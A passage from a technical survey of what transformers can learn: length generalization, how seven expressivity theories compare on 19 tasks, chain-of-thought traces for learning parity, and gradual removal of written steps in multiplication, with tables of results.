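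Earlier results on addition are similar. As Yang and colleagues recount, Nogueira and colleagues found in 2021 that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits. Models trained on 30 digits could generalize to 60, and beyond a certain amount, more data made little difference. Addition lies outside the class that Huang and colleagues' theorem covers, but the theorem does not exclude success at twice the training length. Models must eventually fail at such tasks when the test length grows much faster than the training length.

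### Answers that depend on few tokens

In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) study how many tokens the answer depends on. In their model of a task, k tokens determine the answer and the rest are random noise. The learner has access to the exact average loss on lengths between L/2 and L, and it picks the best function from a class that applies attention to groups of k tokens.

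They prove that the learner generalizes if k stays fixed and the relevant tokens always lie within a fixed distance of each other, at most a quarter of L. The error at a longer length M is at most

η(L) · η(M) · L · M² · δ,

where δ is the error of the best function in the class, and the η terms measure how unevenly the relevant tokens are spread over the positions. If some function in the class is perfect, δ is zero and the error is zero at every length. Otherwise the bound can be very loose, because L·M² is already 100 million when L is 100 and M is 1,000.

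Depending on few tokens is sufficient for length generalization under these assumptions, but it is not necessary. Majority, for example, depends on every bit, yet it has a C-RASP program and transformers generalize well on it.

Golowich and colleagues tested the idea with a version of parity in which special tokens mark the bits that count. They trained models on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 500, varying the number of marked bits separately from the length. Models trained with up to eight marked bits generalized almost perfectly to length 500. These models can evidently find a few relevant bits in a sequence ten times longer than any in training, so greater length alone does not explain why models fail on ordinary parity.

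### Four causes of failure

A model that fails on long inputs may have any of four problems, and different experiments can reveal them.

| Cause | Experiment | Does a change of positional encoding repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen positions or distances | Keep the tokens and change only their position numbers | Yes |
| Attention spread too thin | Add irrelevant tokens, then sharpen the attention | Not by itself |
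| Unseen intermediate values | Vary the count at a fixed length, then the length at a fixed count | No |
| No single solution for all lengths | Train on longer and longer inputs | Only if the difficulty lies in locating tokens |

Many models learn a separate vector for each position. If the training inputs never go past position 50, the vector for position 51 keeps its random starting value. Zhou et al. and Huang et al. avoided this by starting their training examples at random positions, which trained every vector. Models trained on parity still failed on longer inputs, so untrained vectors did not cause that failure.

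Random starting positions do not add longer distances to training, since two tokens in a 50-token example are never more than 49 places apart. The PoSE technique cuts each training sequence in two and leaves a random gap in the position numbers between the parts, so that short sequences include large distances. Position coupling gives the same number to tokens that belong together, such as corresponding digits in an addition problem. Golowich and colleagues prove that an idealized form of coupling removes the need for relevant tokens to be close together, and they conjecture the same for PoSE. Leaving out positional encodings also avoids untrained position vectors, but it can remove information the task needs. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models without positional encodings failed to generalize when copying strings without repeated symbols, while models with learned position vectors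 succeeded.

Attention spreads more thinly over longer inputs because softmax gives every token some weight. If the relevant token's score is 5 higher than each of the others, it receives 75% of the weight among 50 tokens, 23% among 500 and 3% among 5,000. A new positional encoding does not prevent this if the scores stay the same. Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input length can prevent it, and Huang and colleagues include this scaling in their theoretical model. With a score advantage of 2 before scaling, the relevant token gets 98% of the weight among 50 tokens and more than 99.9% among 5,000. If scaling up a trained model's scores restores its accuracy, thinly spread attention was the problem. Scaling up the scores does not help a head that is supposed to average over all tokens, as in counting.

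To tell whether unseen intermediate values cause a failure, experimenters have to vary those values separately from length. For parity, they can test long strings with few 1s and strings of the usual length with unusually many 1s. A model that passes the first test but fails the second has a problem with counts. Better positional encodings cannot supply the answer for a count that was missing from training. Random position shifts can still help if the model has tied counts to positions, as Liu and colleagues' parity models seemed to have done.

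When no single solution of bounded complexity exists, the model needs more layers, larger weights or more precision as inputs get longer. Training on longer inputs then extends the range the model can handle, but the solution it learns still fails on inputs far beyond that range. On the counting task, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that training on longer sequences also increased how many tokens beyond the training length the model could handle. A failure to generalize in one experiment does not prove that no general solution exists, because the training inputs may still be shorter than the threshold N₀.

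When adding numbers, the model has trouble finding the matching digits, and position coupling can supply this missing information. Parity needs a different change, because the positions of the 1s do not matter. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes parity, copying and addition as tasks that can be solved by repeating a RASP-L program, with the number of repetitions depending on the input. Looped models trained to adapt the number of repetitions generalized to longer inputs better than the baseline methods.

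## How well do theories predict what trained transformers can do?

Researchers usually test a theory of transformers on tasks they chose with that theory in mind. For example, Li and Cotterell (2025) show in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that transformers with fixed precision can recognize exactly the languages that a certain fragment of temporal logic can define. The transformers they trained generalized perfectly to longer inputs on languages inside this class and consistently failed on languages outside it. In a harder test, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on the same 19 tasks, many of which they picked because the theories disagree about them, and no theory predicted every result correctly.

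### Seven theories

Each theory classifies tasks as easy or hard for a single forward pass of a fixed-size transformer.

- **Star-free** assumes that each attention head picks out a single earlier position, which lets a transformer recognize the order of events but not count periodically, as parity requires.
- **AC0** also assumes hard attention, but lets positions draw on later ones, and counts as easy whatever constant-depth circuits without threshold gates can solve.
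- **TC0** allows soft attention and counts as easy whatever constant-depth threshold circuits can solve.
- **C-RASP** counts as easy whatever the counting programs of the previous section can solve.
- **MPC** (massively parallel computation) treats positions as machines that exchange limited messages for a fixed number of rounds but can compute anything in between.
- **BAPO** (bounded attention prefix oracle) cuts the input in two and counts a task as easy if a short summary of the first part, plus a few tokens from it, is always enough to finish the task from the second part.
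- **Sensitivity** counts a task as hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length.

Only Sensitivity is about training, and it applies to just nine of the tasks because it requires random bits as input. The other theories are about expressivity, but in different ways. AC0 and TC0 are upper limits on what certain transformers can do, so "easy" only means that the theory does not rule the task out. C-RASP programs translate into transformers, so transformers may still be able to solve a task outside C-RASP. BAPO has no proven relation to transformers. Altabaa and colleagues applied each theory's rule for classifying tasks regardless of these differences, and proved the missing predictions themselves.

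### Nineteen tasks and three tests

The new tasks include lookup tasks, where the model must return the symbol at a given position or fetch two or three bits and combine them. They also include fixed-position tasks, where the answer depends on two or three positions that the input doesn't specify, so the model must learn which positions matter from the training data.

The induction tasks consist of hops. One hop finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol after it. In the string c a b c d b, one hop from the final b leads to the c after the earlier b, and a second hop leads to the a after the earlier c. In the graph tasks, the input lists the links of a graph, and the task is to determine whether a particular link is in the list (edge existence) or whether a path joins two points (reachability).

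In the first test, Altabaa and colleagues trained each four-layer transformer on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. They tried five amounts of training data, from 256 to 65,536 examples, with five runs each.

The second test used models trained on problems of size 8 to 32 and evaluated on sizes up to 256. It covered 27 configurations, combining three model sizes with nine ways of encoding positions, again with five runs each.

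The third test used five language models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples. Sizes went up to 128.

The grades in all three tests are based on the best run or model. To pass on most tasks, it had to get at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy at the largest size, which means 95% correct on a yes-or-no question. The second test also required a single trained model to pass at every smaller size. A dash in the table means the test did not cover the task or used a version too different to compare.

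| Task | Theories that predict "easy" | Learned at size 256? | Generalized from 32 to 256? | Solved by a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? Is any bit 1? | All seven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | TC0, C-RASP, MPC, Sensitivity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parity | TC0, MPC, BAPO | No | No | No |
| Lookup of one symbol | AC0, TC0, MPC, BAPO, Sensitivity | Yes | – | No |
| Lookup and combination of bits (2 tasks) | AC0, TC0, MPC, BAPO, Sensitivity | No | – | No |
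| Fixed positions (2 tasks) | All seven | Yes | Yes | – |
| Binary addition | AC0, TC0, MPC, Sensitivity | No | No | No |
| Brackets, limited depth (2 tasks) | All except Sensitivity | Yes | No | No |
| Brackets of one type, any depth | TC0, C-RASP, MPC | No | Yes | No |
| Brackets of two types, any depth | TC0, MPC | No | No | No |
| Induction, one hop | Star-free, AC0, TC0, MPC, BAPO | Yes | Yes | No |
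| Induction, two or three hops (2 tasks) | Star-free, AC0, TC0, MPC, BAPO | No | No | No |
| Edge existence | AC0, TC0, MPC, BAPO | No | No | Yes |
| Reachability (2 tasks) | None | No | No | No |

A few predictions are for a slightly different task from the one the models performed. For addition, the predictions are about whether a transformer can check a proposed sum, but the models had to write out the sum bit by bit. For brackets, they are about whether a transformer can recognize a balanced string, but the models had to list, after each bracket, every symbol that could legally come next.

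### Agreement counts and an always-hard baseline

The next table gives the number of correct predictions for each theory. The last row is a rule that calls every task hard.

| Theory | Tasks called hard | Learning at a given size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 12 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 11 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
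| BAPO | 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 19 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Among the theories, C-RASP makes the most correct predictions in every test. But the always-hard rule beats TC0 and MPC in the first test, ties with Star-free in the second, and beats every theory in the third, which uses language models. In that test, C-RASP gets three fewer tasks right than the rule. It correctly predicts that the all-or-any task is easy, but it also predicts that majority and three of the bracket tasks are easy, and no language model solved those.

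In the first and third tests, the six theories that cover all the tasks rank by how many tasks they classify as hard. C-RASP classifies the most tasks as hard, although Altabaa and colleagues describe Star-free as the most restrictive theory.

C-RASP's tendency to label tasks "hard" explains only part of its success. Assigning 12 "hard" labels to the 19 tasks at random would get about 10 tasks right in the first test, about 8 in the second and about 11 in the third. C-RASP got 16, 13 and 12. It is therefore quite informative about small transformers trained on a single task, but there is little sign that C-RASP or any of the other theories can predict which tasks a language model solves without reasoning.

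With so few tasks, a single different outcome could erase C-RASP's lead over Star-free in the first test. The outcomes also depend on how many designs the researchers tried. For brackets of one type with unlimited depth, models in the first test failed after training on strings of 256 pairs, yet a model in the second test succeeded at 256 pairs after training on at most 32. The first test used one positional encoding, whereas the second used nine. The success came from one of five runs in one of 27 configurations. That configuration had no positional encoding, which fits C-RASP well because its program for brackets uses only counts. Other tasks needed other encodings, and none of the seven theories predicts which.

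### Why "hard" predictions hold up better

Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions and 47 of 83 "easy" predictions were right in the first test. On longer inputs, 27 of 34 "hard" predictions and 33 of 68 "easy" ones were right. On language models, 38 of 40 "hard" predictions and 11 of 69 "easy" ones were right.

Some of this gap only reflects how many tasks turned out to be hard. In the language model test, 15 of the 17 tasks were hard, so calling a randomly chosen task "hard" would be right 88% of the time, not far below the theories' 95%. In the first test, it would be right only 58% of the time, so the theories' 85% is a clear improvement.

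There is also a logical reason for the gap, since training must fail if no solution exists, but the existence of a solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Some theories also allow more computation than a transformer can perform. MPC and BAPO put no limit on the computation at a single position, so they class the S5 task as easy, although a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve it at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ. The 19 tasks did not include S5.

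C-RASP's "hard" predictions don't have this logical backing, because C-RASP does not cover everything transformers can do. Its predictions that single lookups and one-hop induction would be hard were wrong. Altabaa and colleagues explain that these errors arise because a C-RASP program can count earlier tokens but cannot retrieve a particular one based on the current token.

They prove how much this costs. Suppose the input lists L keys, each with a value of +1 or −1, and then names one key whose value the program must return. All the program retains of the list is its counts. If there are s counts, each between 0 and L, they can take at most (L + 1)^s combinations of values, and these have to distinguish all 2^L possible lists. Therefore

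s ≥ L / log₂(L + 1).

For L = 2^20, about a million keys, the program needs more than 52,000 counts, while a single softmax attention head can do the task with vectors of 22 numbers.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained models on this task with up to 64 keys. Ordinary softmax models always reached 100% accuracy. Models whose heads had to average over all earlier positions fell to about 55% at 64 keys, close to guessing. The theorem alone does not explain this failure, because 64 counts are enough for 64 keys and would fit in the larger models' vectors of 256 numbers. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge that these models may also have had trouble learning.

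### Right predictions with the wrong reason

Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP all imply that a transformer cannot express parity, so they correctly predict failure on it. But the models already failed at eight bits, where expressivity can't be the obstacle. Each of the 256 eight-bit strings occurred about 256 times in the largest training set, and a model with roughly three million weights has room to memorize 256 answers. Yet accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs.

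Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length, using softmax attention and position vectors of practical size. The trained models also had four layers, so longer strings do not require more layers than they had.

Sensitivity also predicts the failure, with training as the cause. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that this explanation comes closest to the real mechanism. However, the theorem is about very long inputs, and eight bits is very short, so the theorem does not explain this result by itself.

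Two-hop induction is a similar case. C-RASP predicts that it is hard because it requires fetching particular tokens. It predicts the same for one-hop induction, but small transformers learned that task at every size, and five of the 27 configurations generalized to size 256. Small transformers solved two hops only at size 8 and never solved three. A construction by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky needs only three layers for two or three hops, so the hard part seems to be learning to chain the hops.

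In edge existence, the model reads a list of directed links and must say whether a given link was among them. Star-free and C-RASP correctly predict that small transformers fail, again because this kind of lookup is inexpressible in either theory when the graph can grow. Altabaa and colleagues then tried dense supervision, labelling every link in the list by whether it was the one in question, in addition to labelling the final answer. With these labels, the models solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run got 87% of the way from chance to perfect. One of the 27 configurations generalized to graphs of 256 points.

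This suggests that learning was the obstacle, but the experiment changed both the labelling and the position of the question. In the original format, the question came after the list, so a model had to store all the links and search them later. In the dense version, the question came first, so the model could compare each link with it immediately. To give the final answer, it then only had to check whether any comparison had succeeded, which is close to the easiest task in the collection. A run with the question first and only the final answer labelled would have separated the effects of the two changes.

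### Why did earlier models learn parity?

The failure at eight bits seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose shallow transformers learned parity on strings of 100 bits. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Liu and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues, first test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 random bits, one token each | 8 to 256 random bits, one token each |
| Labels | The parity after every bit | Only the parity of the whole string |
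| Training data | New strings throughout | 256 to 65,536 examples, repeated for a total of 524,288 |
| Depth | 1 to 16 layers | 4 layers |
| Run that counts | Best of 20 | Best of 5 for each amount of data |
| Score | Share of all states correct | Share of final answers correct |

Input format and run selection cannot explain the conflict, because both teams used essentially the same format and selected their best run. The scoring does not explain it either, because although early states are easy to get right, Liu and colleagues' best runs got more than 99% of all states right.

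The labels are the most likely explanation. Labels for the first few bits give training an easy place to start, whereas no smaller group of bits provides any information about the parity of the whole string. Labeling every position also provides more feedback, and Liu and colleagues' models could receive hundreds of times as many labels in total.

Other results also suggest that supervising intermediate steps helps transformers learn. On the S5 task, Liu and colleagues' transformers did worse as labels became sparser. Altabaa and colleagues' models learned the parity of two or three fixed positions from final answers alone, but at each size from 64 up, at most one of 25 runs succeeded. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the parity of an unknown set of bits when its training includes the running parity. Without such steps, this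 problem is hard for a broad class of learning methods that resemble gradient descent.

The training procedure may also matter. The models that failed at eight bits were trained for only 2,048 steps at a constant learning rate, and a longer or differently tuned run might have succeeded. Neither paper compares otherwise identical parity models trained with and without the intermediate labels, which would be the most direct test.

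The results do not conflict on longer inputs. Liu and colleagues' models lost accuracy beyond their training length, and none of the 27 configurations generalized to size 256 on parity.

The difference in labels also affects comparisons among the 19 tasks. The models got a label after every symbol for brackets, but only one label per string for parity. The first test therefore does not show that brackets of limited depth are easier to learn than parity under equal conditions.

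### Language models with reasoning off and on

Language models and small transformers failed on different tasks. With reasoning off, the language models could reliably check whether all bits were 1 and whether an edge was in a list, but they failed on majority and single lookups as the inputs grew. The small transformers learned majority and single lookups but failed to learn whether an edge was in a list.

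In practice, the small transformers and the language models were given different tasks. Each small transformer was trained on only one task, and in the lookup task it received each position as its own token. A language model received the position as a number in ordinary text and had to work out which symbol it referred to. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory of language models must also account for their data, tokens and training. The five models also do not represent the current frontier. They did not include GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than its predecessor on visual puzzles without a reasoning trace.

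Altabaa and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the same prompts and let it reason at medium effort. It solved all the tasks up to the largest size, 128, except brackets, binary addition and the lookup task that asks whether three particular bits are all 1. The failures on brackets probably come from the answer format, since a string of 128 pairs requires 257 lists of legal next symbols. On addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of the answers, depending on the format, and these were counted as wrong. Excluding them would raise accuracy at some middle sizes by up to 58 percentage points, but GPT-5 would still not pass at size 128.

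These results don't contradict the seven theories, which cover only a single forward pass. It is also unclear from them why GPT-5 needed a reasoning trace. If standard conjectures hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve reachability in one pass on large enough graphs. But a transformer can express parity in one pass, and GPT-5 solved it at 128 bits only when it could reason first.

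## Do written steps make a serial algorithm learnable, and can they be removed later?

GPT-5 solved parity on 128 bits only when it could reason before answering, although a transformer can express parity in one forward pass. A reasoning trace can therefore help in some way other than by adding serial steps. It may help by letting the model learn many small functions, each of which depends on only a few tokens, instead of a single function from the whole input to the answer.

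### Parity as a running total

A trace for parity can be the running total modulo 2. For the string 1 0 1 1, that trace is 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new total depends only on the previous total and the next bit, so a few short strings contain every case the model has to learn.

Theorists often study a harder version, in which the answer is the parity of the bits at k secret positions among n. The positions are the same in every example, and the model has to discover them from the data. This is difficult without a written trace because someone who knows all but one of the secret bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer.

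Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* that a one-layer transformer can express such parities with or without a trace. Learning them without a trace takes a number of examples exponential in k if training makes only a few passes over the data and the model is too small to store many examples in its weights. If the training data include the running totals, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to n.

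Suppose the secret bits are the first, second and fourth. The trace then contains the first bit, the sum of the first two, and the sum of all three, each modulo 2. Given the total so far, exactly one input bit is related to the next total. The gradient can pick out this bit from the start, and training moves almost all the attention onto it.

Wen and colleagues confirmed this with standard GPT-2-type models of one to four layers, trained on new examples at every step. On strings of 30 bits, the number of examples needed without traces rose exponentially as k went from 1 to 4. On strings of 100 bits, a one-layer model with one attention head learned the task with traces for values of k from 20 to 100. Without traces, it failed to learn the task within the limit of ten million examples once k reached 4.

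### What the gradient can detect

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, calculate how much the gradient reveals in each case. They write the bits as +1 and −1, so the parity is a product. They arrange the steps as a tree in which the first level multiplies pairs of secret bits, the next multiplies pairs of those products, and so on. With 32 secret bits among 64, the tree has 31 steps on five levels.

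If the only label is the final answer, the target could be any of about 1.8 × 10^18 sets of positions. On random bits, the parities of two different sets are uncorrelated, so the gradient barely depends on which set is correct. More exactly, if there are H possible sets and F limits the size of the model's own gradients, the variance of the loss gradient across the possible targets is at most

F² / H.

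Very small errors in the gradient can hide such a weak signal. The hardness theorem assumes worst-case errors, so ordinary rounding may do less harm. The data contain enough information to find the secret positions. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds them from about as many examples as there are bits.

With a label for every step, training only has to find the right pair of values for each one. There are 2,016 pairs among 64 bits. If x(m) is the label for step m, and a and b are two candidate positions, the gradient contains the average of

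x(m) · x(a) · x(b)

over the training examples. For the right pair, this product is always 1. For a wrong pair, it averages out to around 1/√N with N examples, or about 0.003 for 100,000. The first update therefore already increases the attention to the right pair. Kim and Suzuki prove that one update is enough to learn any such parity, if the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the number of bits. Their model has a head start, because its MLP is built to multiply two values and training only has to find out where to look.

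### Room for steps is not enough

In their experiments, Kim and Suzuki trained one-layer models on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, 32 of them secret. All the models could carry out the intermediate steps, but the training differed:

| What training corrected | Earlier steps the model used during training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | Its own | No better than guessing |
| Every step | Its own | Better steps, but a final answer no better than guessing |
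| Every step | The correct ones | Solved |
| Every step | Its own, with a filter that blocked each level until the one below carried information | Solved, one level after another |

The first model's extra steps were numbers rather than words, so the error in the final answer could in principle flow back through all of them. Even so, the steps did not help, and the model failed to learn. A model with several layers in place of the repeated steps did no better. The second model failed because early mistakes made all the later steps wrong. Feeding in the correct earlier steps, a method called teacher forcing, avoids this problem.

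The theorem by Abbe and colleagues on unguided scratchpads leads to the same conclusion for models that write tokens. A randomly initialized transformer starts by writing text unrelated to the problem. This text makes the final answer no easier to predict, so training provides no signal about what the model should have written.

Abbe and colleagues therefore distinguish an unguided scratchpad from an "educated" one, whose steps a designer chooses and labels. In the cycle task, the model has to determine whether two points in a graph lie on the same ring. The educated scratchpad lists the points along the ring, starting with one of the two. If the list returns to its start without reaching the other point, the answer is no. To write each next point, the model mainly has to find the link from the current one. With these scratchpads, transformers easily learned the task at sizes where training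 on answers alone had failed.

The theorem does not cover pretrained models. A model pretrained on text in which people work through problems will at least sometimes write useful steps, and training that rewards only correct answers can then make those steps more frequent.

### How many examples each kind of label takes

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained the same six-layer transformer with different labels to add up a sequence of numbers modulo m, and measured how much data it needed. The task is parity when m is 2. For each setting, they looked for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded on new sequences. The table gives the results for parity on strings of mixed lengths.

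| Model and labels | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 bits | Up to 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | Not learned |
| Transformer, running parity as a label at each bit | 27 | 313 | 2,000 |
| Transformer, running parity written out after the input | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| LSTM, running parity as a label at each bit | 4 | 4 | 2 |

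A label at each bit provides dense supervision but no trace, because the model never reads the labels back. With these labels, the transformer succeeded at 20 bits, where it had failed without them. Writing the totals out then cut the data it needed by more than half. A trace helped much more for sums modulo 5. At lengths up to 20, the transformer needed 1,700 examples with a trace and two million with a label at each number.

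These results support the view that labels at every bit explain why Liu and colleagues' transformers learned parity while those of Altabaa and colleagues failed on eight bits. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the architecture the same, and at 20 bits the labels determined whether the transformer learned parity. But at a fixed length of ten bits, their transformer learned parity from final answers alone, using 364 of the 1,024 possible strings. It could train for up to 250,000 steps, compared with 2,048 in the failed runs on eight bits, so those runs may have failed mainly because they were too short.

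The entry "not learned" also does not rule out success with a smaller training set. The search began with the largest possible set and stopped if the model failed on it, but a larger set can make parity harder to learn. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model without traces on 20-bit strings with six secret bits. It succeeded with 50,000 examples that it saw repeatedly, but failed with a million. With 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible strings, nearly every model they tried reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes through the data. With traces, five passes were enough.

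Repetition partly made up for the missing trace, but it took 200 times as many passes. In the successful run, the loss stayed flat for a long time while attention slowly concentrated on fewer tokens, then fell once all the heads were selective. With or without the trace, the model apparently had to find the relevant bits, and the trace made this much easier.

### Where traces fail on longer inputs

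A written trace does not guarantee length generalization. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their transformers on sequences twice as long as any in training, and accuracy was close to chance with every kind of label, including written traces. The rule for updating the total is the same at every length, so the difficulty must come from something other than a change in the rule.

The difficulty probably lies in finding the next number. The totals came after the whole input, so if every string has 30 bits, the bit the model needs for its next step is always the same distance back. With strings of mixed lengths, that distance changes from string to string, and doubling the length produces distances that never occurred in training. The number of training examples needed fits this explanation. With traces, learning parity took only 20 examples at a fixed length of 30, but 744 examples at mixed lengths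 up to 20.

Training on one length also did little to help the models with other lengths. For sums modulo 5 with traces, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a single model for all lengths up to ten needed about 3.6 times as many examples as separate models for each length needed in total. For an LSTM with a label at each number, however, training on one length did help with the others.

Abbe and colleagues found a similar failure even when the input did not get longer. They trained a model on cycle-task graphs with 40 points, where the trace had to follow a path of ten links. The model was perfect on these graphs but failed on graphs of the same size with paths of 20 links, because it had overfitted to the number of steps in its training traces.

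Their inductive scratchpad prevents this by hiding every earlier state except the last. It also renumbers the positions, so the model receives the hundredth step in the same form as the second. The model then learns one function that maps the question and the current state to the next state. With this change, it solved the graphs with paths of 20 links.

On parity, models trained with an inductive scratchpad on up to 30 bits generalized to 50 or 55. On addition, models generalized from 10 to 20 digits with one format and from 4 to 26 with another. These gains required unusual inputs, with random spaces or random extra tokens between the symbols. A designer also has to know in advance what the state should contain.

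Liu and colleagues used a different layout for parity, with each state written directly after its bit, which kept the next bit close by. Traces in this layout did not improve length generalization on their own. The models that stayed accurate on longer strings also had an attention bias towards recent tokens. A correct trace does not prove that the model relied on it because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model can ignore the written states and still compute the parity from all the bits at once.

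How far a learned trace extends can also depend on the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer transformer without positional encodings. Its input is a list of statements, each giving one variable as the result of applying an action to another. At each step of the trace, the model must find the statement that applies an action to the variable it has just computed.

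They prove that gradient descent learns two kinds of such tasks. In the first, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other. For example, only "add three hours" moves a clock's hour hand from 2 to 5. In the second, many actions have the same effect on the state. For example, if the state is the position of one object among five, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move that object from second place to fifth.

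After training on short problems, the model solves much longer problems of the first kind, but problems of the second kind only up to a constant factor longer. The limit for the first kind is d^c, where d is the greatest length in the setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Huang, Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which concentrates on the right statements in the first kind of task but remains partly on irrelevant ones in the second. Their experiments with a cycle of six states and with rearrangements of five objects showed the same contrast.

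For the second kind, the model can extend its own range by writing traces for problems twice as long as those it trained on, training on these traces, and repeating the procedure. Each round doubles the length, so ten rounds multiply it by about a thousand. The proof also closes part of the gap between expressivity and learnability. A fixed-depth transformer cannot track an object through rearrangements of five objects in one pass if TC0 and NC1 differ, but the proof shows that gradient descent learns to do it with a trace.

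### Taking the steps away again

A trace provides labels during training and working memory when the model answers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) tried to use traces for training but not for answering. They trained a model to write out its steps, then deleted the steps from the training text a few tokens at a time.

To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learned to write 48 and 360, the two partial products, and then 408. All the numbers had their digits reversed, so the trace was "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer "8 0 4". In general, if z(1) to z(m) are the tokens of the trace and the first s of them are gone, training minimizes

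−log P(z(s+1), …, z(m), answer | question).

In the example, s goes from 0 to 6, after which the model has to give the answer directly.

Parity shows why removing the written steps gradually could help. When the first running total is removed, the model has to find the parity of two bits in one pass. When the second is removed too, it has to handle three bits, but by then it can already handle two. Each stage is only slightly harder than the one before, whereas training on answers alone requires the model to learn the whole computation at once.

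Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) on 808,000 multiplication problems of each size. The table gives the share of answers with every digit correct.

| | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained and tested with steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
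| Length of the removed trace, in tokens | 46 | 74 | 148 | 246 |

The network could represent a nearly perfect solution to nine-digit multiplication, but training on answers did not produce it. The solution spans multiple forward passes, though, because the model still writes the answer one digit at a time, lowest digit first. An 18-digit product therefore gets at least 18 passes, and each pass can use the digits already written.

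Training on answers alone can also do better than the first row suggests. MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, answered without steps in the same comparison. The 100-million-parameter version got 80% of four-digit products and 56% of five-digit products right, and the two-billion-parameter version got 95% and 90%. Size without suitable training helped much less. GPT-4, answering directly after seeing five examples, got only 4% of four-digit products right.

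On seven-digit problems, Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data. Removing 16, or starting from the end of the trace, lowered accuracy. So did omitting either of two measures to stabilize training. One was resetting the optimizer, which computes the model's updates, after each removal. The other was removing a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases, which gave the model early practice at the next stage.

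GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply eleven-digit numbers with all the written steps removed. With only some of the steps removed, it still got more than 70% of the answers right and answered four times as fast as with all the steps written out.

Results were also weaker on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words:

| Model | Trained on answers only | Steps removed gradually | With steps |
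|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The traces for these problems had only about 20 tokens. Removing them lowered GPT-2 Small's accuracy by 11 percentage points, while removing 246 tokens of multiplication steps lowered it by only one point. The length of a trace is therefore a poor guide to how easily a model can do without it. The multiplication traces were probably easier to remove because long multiplication always uses the same steps, many of which can run in parallel, while each word problem requires the model to work out which steps to take. The much larger Phi-3 gained the least from gradual removal, so model size alone does not determine the result either.

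### What goes wrong with multiplication

Multiplication lies in TC0, so the known limits on fixed-depth transformers do not rule it out. But each digit of the answer can depend on many digits of the input, which the model has to find and combine correctly. In a product of two nine-digit numbers, for example, the ninth digit from the right depends on nine products of digit pairs, plus any carry from the eight columns to its right.

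*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a model that learned multiplication with a trace during training and no longer needed it. The paper reports that this model computed the correct long-range dependencies, meaning that it combined the distant digits each part of the answer requires. According to the paper, standard training, which uses gradient descent to teach a transformer to predict the next token, fails because it does not encourage the model to learn those dependencies. The paper also describes a simple example in which a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for certain solutions, overcomes the problem. A removable trace is therefore not the only way to lead training to the solution.

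*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that long-range dependencies arise in multiplication only because transformers read numbers as a one-dimensional row of digits. If the products of all digit pairs are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters that repeats a local rule is enough. But language models do read numbers as rows of tokens, so they still face these dependencies. In both accounts, the difficulty depends on how training presents the task, and the number of operations in long multiplication does not explain it.

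### Learning to combine facts without a trace

With enough data, a model can also learn to answer without ever being trained on a trace. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on questions that chain two, three or four facts. "Who is the teacher of Anna's brother?" would have two hops, because the model must find the brother and then his teacher. The models had to answer in a single forward pass.

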